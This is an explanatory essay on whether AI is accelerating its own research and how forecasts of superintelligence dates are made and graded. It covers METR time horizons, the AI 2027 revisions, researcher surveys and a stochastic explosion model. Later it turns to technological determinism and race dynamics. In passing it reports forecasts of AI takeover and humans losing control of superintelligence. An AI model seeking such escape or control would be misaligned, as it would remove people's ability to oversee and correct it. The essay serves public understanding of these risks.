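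Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about smaller decisions. It chose 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong path, and asked models what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how each session turned out then compared the AI's suggestion with the human's. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because every example was a human mistake, these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

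It is unclear how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the field arrive years apart. If so, agents that do only the routine work could speed up research a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

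Anthropic's experience suggests that judgement becomes more important as the rest of the work gets easier. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Chips are scarce, so someone has to decide which experiments to run, and a model that can't tell a serious flaw from a minor one would be little help. An agent can compensate for poor judgement by trying many ideas that are quick to test and keeping whatever scores best, but not when an experiment takes months and uses most of the company's computers.

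### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

Some trends appear to be accelerating. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Epoch AI's index of ability has also risen faster since about April 2024. But AI is very unlikely to have caused the 2024 change by doing AI research, because Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025.

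In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview seemed to be a further jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd points out that this was a single model, and that an unusually large increase in training compute may explain the jump. If so, the next models would fall back towards the old trend. He thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

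Ramez Naam, another writer on technology, doubts that the jump was as large as it looked. Anthropic had reported it on its own version of Epoch AI's index. When Naam used Claude to convert the scores to the public scale, the rise was less impressive. Most of the older models' scores in his chart match the public figures, but at least one doesn't. His broader point, that the data show no explosion, seems right for the evidence published so far.

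The best reply is that it is too early to expect a measurable speed-up from AI-led research. AI led about 1% of Anthropic's research in March and 26% in August. The effect of August's research can't be measured until the company has trained and tested a new model that uses it. Even then, a loop that is speeding up and one that is slowing down look almost the same at first, as the worked cases with different returns ratios showed. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, similarly concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

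This reply is a reason an explosion remains possible, but it is not evidence for one. If AI led most of the research for two years and progress on a fixed number of chips still did not speed up, it would be hard to keep attributing that to the delay.

Faster progress alone won't settle the question, because companies are also buying more computing power. Kwa gives an example in which computing power grows eightfold in two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about 5.1 times as fast. The extra chips account for a factor of 2.55 and the faster researchers for a factor of 2, but someone who saw only the total might credit AI with all of it.

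To separate the two, observers need to know what happens when spending doesn't rise:

| Observation | If the loop feeds itself | If more computing power drives growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress at a laboratory whose staff and chips stay level | keeps speeding up | stays level or slows |
| Software gains for each unit of computing power spent on research | rise | stay level or fall |
| Boost to research from each equally large step in AI ability | large enough to produce the next step sooner | too small to do so |
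| Work that still needs people | shrinks quickly enough not to hold up the rest | sets the pace |

The first row describes the clearest test, but laboratories rarely hold anything constant, and restricting one project may not help. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on those models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop.

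For the second row, Anthropic would have to publish how much computing power its research used, as well as how much went into training the final model. Kaplan's disclosure that most 2026 Claude models needed fewer than 10^26 calculations suggests that larger training runs did not produce most of their gains, but the company may have run many more experiments to find the better methods.

Todd also suggests watching the price of computing power. If better algorithms make each chip more useful faster than factories can supply new ones, the price should rise. Outsiders can see this price, but a surge in ordinary customers would also push it up.

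A laboratory could measure the third row directly by randomly choosing which teams get a new model while the others keep the old one for a few weeks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. METR's developers refused to give up AI altogether, but waiting a few weeks for the latest version is a much smaller sacrifice. The teams would need to be large, because a 15% gain is easy to miss when some projects succeed and others fail. They would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as research progress, since counting merged code would favor whichever model writes the most lines.

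## How well have predicted dates held up, and what do today's rest on?

Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, so many of those dates have already passed. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear in the twentieth century, and none did. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists his forecast beside others by leading figures in AI:

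| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Due | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 10 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | 20 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | 35 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | researchers have largely solved the problem of creating AI | 1997 | 30 |
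| Hans Moravec | 1988 | computers with humanlike abilities | about 2010 | 22 |

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the date Simon and Newell gave. The catalogue can't show how often such forecasts succeed, because it leaves out the ones that came true.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for AI that matches people and 2045 for the singularity, are also still ahead. He has kept to 2029 for more than twenty years, and for most of that time most AI researchers thought it was far too early. Several forecasters now expect similar AI even sooner.

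### Do forecasters pick dates they will live to see?

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds onto computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, each of them had predicted this for the year they would turn seventy. The idea that hopeful forecasts fall just within the forecaster's lifetime later became known as the Maes–Garreau law.

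In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a strong form of the Maes-Garreau law, in which forecasters predict that AI will arrive exactly at the end of their own lives. They took 95 usable predictions from a database of 257 and compared the predicted dates with each forecaster's life expectancy. The dates were scattered widely, many of them well before or after the forecaster's expected death, so this strong form failed. A mild preference for dates one might live to see would be harder to rule out.

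The famous cases are also inconclusive. Good was 84 at the end of 2000, and Vinge would have been 86 in 2030. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, but 97 in 2045.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that forecasters most often predicted human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and that the forecasts already proven wrong clustered in much the same way. Simon's 20 years and Moravec's 22 both fit this pattern. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest readers, but few will remember to check it.

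### What surveys of researchers predicted

Surveys don't rely only on people who volunteer a date. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports answers from 2,778 researchers, and nearly all its questions were repeated from surveys in 2016 and 2022. It asked about human-level AI in two ways, which VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* explains. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, while "full automation of labour" means that they can do the same for every occupation.

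| Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The dates for occupations (second row) should therefore be no later than the dates for tasks (first row), yet in 2023 they were 69 years later. AI Impacts notes that the two questions have always drawn very different answers. Perhaps people imagine a laboratory demonstration when they read "task" and a hospital without doctors when they read "occupation". Anyone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 is quoting a date that depends on the question's wording as much as on the researchers' beliefs.

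The dates also moved by 13 and 48 years between surveys taken fourteen months apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so a large revision was reasonable, but it also shows that the respondents had not held their earlier views firmly.

The published medians also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's three points, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Suppose five researchers give a 90%, 60%, 20%, 10% and 5% chance of human-level AI by some year. Their average is 37% and their median is 20%, so the same answers can produce quite different published forecasts.

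Forecasts of when AI would solve a major mathematical problem can already be checked. VentureBeat reports that in 2023 the researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 over 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054, 30 years ahead. An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before that median date.

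A newer panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), did somewhat better. It follows the same people over time and asks about measurable events. Its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 10%. Across all questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the experts' forecasts implied much slower progress than AI companies' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

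*Introducing LEAP*, a summary of the panel's results, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Rapid progress would mean AI that outcompetes any software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. A reader objected that the summary had probably misreported the answers to this question, so these figures deserve little weight.

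Researchers' expectations also vary with where they work. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but not on when it might happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they have also chosen to work at companies that expect a great deal of AI, and they often own shares in them. Twenty-five interviews can't show which of these explains the gap.

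### Too early about people, too late about tests

Todd compared a number of forecasts from 2025 with what happened over the following eighteen months. Most were too cautious, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most others) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
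| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. Todd blames his own errors partly on doubting whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often predicted a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread low scores. On the kind of curve these tests follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

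AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him. It tracks eleven well-known public predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. Only one of the five came true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failed predictions include the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. However, five predictions are a very small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones.

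The two records are consistent because they cover different kinds of prediction. Forecasters usually expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and expected AI to replace people sooner than it has. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on total output and employment by now. He thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. A forecast of superintelligence involves both kinds of prediction, so it's hard to say whether its date should be moved earlier or later.

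### How METR's time horizon becomes a date

Many current forecasts start from a measurement by METR called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to an AI system and works out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time people need, at which the system succeeds half the time. An AI with a twelve-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take people twelve hours, though it may finish the others in far less time.

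Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, lists how the horizon has grown:

| Year | System | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon AI needs and whether the doubling time will stay constant. Suppose the target is an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon at 80% reliability was 3 hours in April 2026, so it has to double about 9.4 times. In the table, the next doubling is assumed to take four months.

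| Each doubling takes | Horizon of one working year | Horizon of three working years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as long as the last | mid-2029 | end of 2029 |
| 10% less time than the last | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| 20% less time than the last | autumn 2027 | autumn 2027 |

Tripling the target delays the predicted date by six months at most, but the shape of the curve moves it by about two years. The measurements so far don't show which shape is right.

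Shrinking doubling times also make a forecast depend very little on how good AI is today. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take less than 40 months in total, however many there are. Suppose AI had a horizon of 3 seconds in April 2026 instead of 3 hours, which is 3,600 times shorter. The formula would still have it reach a one-year horizon less than eleven months after the real systems. With a constant doubling time, it would be almost four years behind. The forecast date therefore comes from the assumed curve, a criticism the blogger titotal made of the timeline model behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

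There are reasons to expect some shortening. A programmer who can manage a two-week project can probably manage a four-week one, whereas going from one minute to two may require new skills. AI also helps to build its successors. But longer tasks may depend more on judgement, which has improved less than engineering skill. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accept much of the criticism, writing that disagreement about the curve can lead to vastly different predictions and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace all programmers.

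They have therefore added other methods, and prefer one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They measure the gain as the speed-up minus one, so if AI makes programmers three times as fast, the gain is 2. They estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend to the level at which a company would no longer need human programmers. This method doesn't require them to decide which horizon matters, but it depends on productivity estimates, which are often unreliable.

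### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate first programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title as a prediction. The team thought 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the median of the lead author, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, had slipped to 2028 before publication, and others on the team expected the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post adds that readers might think of the story as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

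The most likely year and the median differ because AI can arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives the next four years 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%.

The authors have since revised their forecasts several times. Their forecasts use named milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would rather have, on its own, than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

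| Published | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion: Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: a new model gives dates 3 to 5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: all authors think 2027 likely |

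AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the delay in December 2025 mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the change in April. Data led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also changed his judgement of what the data mean, cutting the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

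The AI 2027 scenario has held up fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months of progress between the scenario's publication and the start of its takeoff in January 2027 would take 32 months, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which gives the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion, according to Todd.

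The authors graded themselves, but against numbers they had published in advance. Their record is good evidence that they understood the following eighteen months better than most people. It is weaker evidence about the takeoff, because it has not begun and depends on how strongly AI research feeds back on itself.

### The revisions of November 2026

METR's inspection of Anthropic led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

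Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this to a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which is about what one gets by counting 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same conversion turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4. The figure of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It also surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

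| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations from their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

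All the authors now think this milestone will probably come in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The dates agree well, but the methods share much of their evidence, including METR's report and Anthropic's figures. If those overstate the acceleration, most of the dates will be too early. A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance may also mean that the model was wrong, the measurement is too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model and reached no firm conclusion. The faster pace covers about a year and only a few releases, so one unusually good AI model could account for much of it.

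Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR but took no part in the inspection, reads the report similarly. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. She notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes a returns ratio safely above 1, but the ratio's value is still disputed.

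Others changed their forecasts too. Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress soon and a possible takeover by AI within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Both forecasts appear in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why the report changed so many minds, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

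### What would count as a hit?

Clark's forecast dates from the spring, before METR's report. He gives at least a 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. He bases this on tests of the separate skills that AI research needs. In one test, AI has to reproduce the results of published papers, and the best score rose from about 21% to over 95% in fifteen months. In another, AI has to carry out the later stages of training small models, and the best systems scored between 25% and 28%, about half the score of human researchers. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but he thinks most progress comes from routine engineering.

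OpenAI's dates are targets rather than forecasts. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might totally fail to meet them. OpenAI announced the intern on time, by its own definition of one. A company that sets a goal also decides how much to spend on reaching it and when to declare success, so meeting a target shows less foresight than making a correct forecast.

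| Date | Source | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| end of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | AI alone is worth more to a company than the best human researchers |
| March 2028 | OpenAI | a true automated AI researcher |
| end of 2028 | Clark | AI could build its successor with no human involved |
| 2029 | Kurzweil | AI matches people at everything |
| 2030 | Vinge | greater-than-human intelligence |
| 2030 | Patel | superintelligence |
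| 2045 | Kurzweil | the singularity |

These are different events, and several would be hard to recognise. A company is unlikely to dismiss all its researchers to test whether it would do better without them. The words "could plausibly" also make Clark's forecast open to dispute. In a practical test, an AI system would have a fixed number of chips and several months to build its successor without human intervention, and judges would compare the result with a model that a human-led team built from the same resources. If the AI's model was at least as good, Clark's forecast would clearly have come true. For Vinge's and Patel's dates, judges would also need to agree on which abilities count, since AI is already better than most mathematicians at proving theorems but still makes research decisions that a good student would avoid.

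A probability has to be graded differently from a plain date. If the event Clark forecast doesn't happen by the end of 2028, he will not have been wrong, because he allowed up to a 40% chance of that. One common score squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it helps that Todd and the *AI 2027* team publish many forecasts that come due sooner.

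### Could anyone know the exact date?

Suppose that forecasters agreed on what to measure, and knew exactly how AI research feeds back on itself. Li and colleagues show that they still might not be able to name the date. The smooth model with a returns ratio of 1.39 makes software efficiency infinite after about 16.6 months. Li and colleagues keep this feedback but replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random moments. Each multiplies efficiency by the same factor, and the chance of another then rises:

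chance of an improvement per day = constant × A^0.39

Here A is software efficiency. The randomness works as in radioactive decay, so a long wait doesn't make the next improvement any more likely to come tomorrow. With this returns ratio an explosion is still certain in the model, but its date depends on luck, and how much depends on the size of the steps:

| Each improvement multiplies efficiency by | Average time to the explosion | 5–95% range | Chance within a year |
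| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The final date is harder to predict when progress comes from a few large improvements than when it comes from hundreds of small ones, because the early and late arrivals of small improvements average out. If every improvement is a doubling, the first takes 4.5 months on average but can easily take one month or ten, and that single wait accounts for about 42% of the variance in the final date. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Engineers make small improvements all the time, but large ones, such as training models to reason step by step, are rare.

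One might expect the forecast to sharpen as the event approaches. It does in days, but not as a share of the time left. After each doubling, all the remaining waits are on average 76% as long as they were before. The future is then a smaller copy of the future that the forecaster faced at the start, with the same proportions:

| Doublings so far | Average time left | 5–95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
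| 0 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 3 | 8.4 months | 4.3 to 14.2 months |
| 6 | 3.8 months | 1.9 to 6.3 months |
| 9 | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |

The upper end of the range is always a little over three times the lower end. To get a range only one month wide, a forecaster would have to wait until about 26 days were left. In this model, each improvement that comes early or late shifts everything after it, whereas no random events along the way change the date of an eclipse.

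If a safety measure takes a year to put in place, work on it must start while efficiency still takes at least 5.6 months to double to be 95% certain that it will be ready in time. In the example, efficiency takes only 4.5 months to double at the start, so it is already too late to be that certain.

Real forecasters also don't know the returns ratio. Li and colleagues use a published range of 0.73 to 2.09 to calculate a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1. If it is, the smooth model reaches infinity after a median of 17 months, with a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten.

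The average wait is infinite, even though every case in the average ends in an explosion. The smooth model's waiting time is inversely proportional to ε, the amount by which λ exceeds β. Values of ε between 0.05 and 0.1 are about half as likely as values between 0.1 and 0.2, but their waits are twice as long, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. Each further halving of the range adds about the same amount again, and the halving can continue forever. A forecast made under such uncertainty can still give a meaningful median date, but not a meaningful average.

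Li and colleagues present all these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts of AI. The model leaves out shortages of chips and data and assumes the returns never change. They also find, as Ord did, that a fixed delay in the loop rules out a vertical asymptote, so forecasters could predict only the date when AI reaches some chosen level.

### How early could an observer notice?

Even if nobody can predict the date, people might hope to notice the acceleration in time. Li and colleagues test this under very favourable conditions. The observer sees every improvement the moment it arrives, knows the original pace, and only has to decide whether progress is steady or has been accelerating at a known rate from the beginning. The table shows how long the observer needs, if progress is accelerating, to decide with at most a 5% risk of error either way.

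| Each improvement multiplies efficiency by | Improvements needed | Average time passed | Average time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

If each improvement is a doubling, the observer becomes sure that progress is accelerating only when it is already about eleven times as fast as at the start. The early waits between improvements provide almost no evidence, because they are nearly as long as they would be under steady progress, and chance variation is much larger than the difference. Later waits differ more from those under steady progress, so the evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. Smaller steps let the observer become sure sooner, because if each step is ten times smaller, the observer needs about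 4.6 times as many, but they arrive about ten times as often.

Outside the model, the observer would have to estimate the original pace from the same data. Li and colleagues suggest that this would require about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. The observer would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The release could be counted as 719 advances, as 372, or as far fewer if only those that matter to AI research are included.

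People outside the laboratories would see even less. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use.

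## Is superintelligence inevitable, or can people change whether and when it comes?

The *AI 2027* team expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, think people have little choice in the matter. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor.

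Technological determinism has stronger and weaker versions. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* describes a strong one, in which culture and politics cannot influence the path that technology takes. In a weaker version, called military–economic adaptationism, people can choose their technology, but those who choose a less effective one lose out in economic and military competition. A treaty to stop AI would fail under the strong version whatever its terms, but under the weaker version it could work if it covered every serious competitor and each could check that the others were complying.

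Barnett and colleagues use the language of the strong version, but their argument mostly supports the weaker one. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that people can permanently give up one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They write about AI that can do every job, but the argument applies at least as well to superintelligence. If it succeeds, it shows that superintelligence will come eventually, but not when.

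### Inventions that several people made at once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) infers from cases like these that if history were rerun, the same inventions would appear in a very similar order.

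Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later.

These cases show that no single inventor was necessary. If Bell had given up, people would have got the telephone from Gray. But the cases don't show what happens when a society tries to stop every inventor, since a law against telephones would have applied to both men. The lists also leave out inventions that could have come much earlier. Wheels and suitcases had both existed long before shops began selling wheeled suitcases in the 1970s.

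Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, street grids, tax officials and standing armies, despite more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe. This is good evidence that societies with similar problems often find similar solutions, but poor evidence about when they find them. People in Mesopotamia could write before 3000 BC, about two thousand years earlier than anyone in Mesoamerica. Ancient Mexicans put wheels on small clay animals but never used carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

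Bostrom's more general technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is plausible over thousands of years, but the conjecture gives no date and allows that people could stop those efforts.

In *On Inevitability*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) objects to the word "inevitable" because almost anything will happen if one waits long enough. A useful claim, he argues, needs a number of years, so he calls an event "10-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within ten years. Someone may reasonably believe that humans won't be the most intelligent beings in a million years, but this is no reason to build superintelligence now. Borretti compares that reasoning to saying that a person who will die someday might as well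 die today.

### Does competition leave any choice?

The argument from competition is more serious because it explains why people might build something they would rather not have. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can restrict a technology only when something else does nearly the same job. The United States could almost stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain likewise failed to keep its industrial machines from spreading in the early nineteenth century because smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years.

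Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, however. Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them, yet only nine countries have them today. Competition made some countries build the bomb, but diplomacy and pressure kept many others from doing so. Competition therefore doesn't force every capable country to follow, though such restraint would offer little protection if one superintelligence were enough to cause a catastrophe.

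Whether a country does better by building depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose that two countries can each build superintelligence or hold back, and that each values the possible results as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We build | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is above two thirds. Both countries prefer a world without superintelligence, but they will build it anyway if neither trusts the other enough. Inspections could help by raising p.

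Suppose that being the only country to build is worth 5 instead of 3. Building is then worth 2 + 3p, which is always more than the 4p from not building, so each country builds no matter what it expects the other to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. An agreement would also need penalties large enough to make cheating unattractive.

Borretti thinks the real values are more favourable to restraint than either example. He expects humans to lose control of any superintelligence, so the country that builds it first would gain nothing. He argues that Chinese leaders can understand this as well as Western ones, so both sides have reason to cooperate. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts similarly questioned whether a race makes sense when the winner may be destroyed too.

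Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He believes that people can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. So the dispute about competition is partly about safety, because a government has much less reason to race if it doesn't expect to control what it builds.

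Kulveit adds that the determinist argument treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. People are not very good at coordinating now, but he thinks they could get better at it and then choose among technologies deliberately. That may be right in the long run, but it helps with superintelligence only if coordination improves quickly enough.

### How an early choice can last

Even if some kind of superintelligence is very likely, its design may depend on early choices. Economists call a process path-dependent when early events make one option cheaper or easier, so later buyers keep choosing it.

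Nuclear reactors are a standard example. In the 1950s the US Navy developed water-cooled reactors for its submarines. The first large civilian power station in the United States used a related design, and manufacturers then had more experience with water than with other coolants. Most of the world's power reactors now use ordinary water as a coolant.

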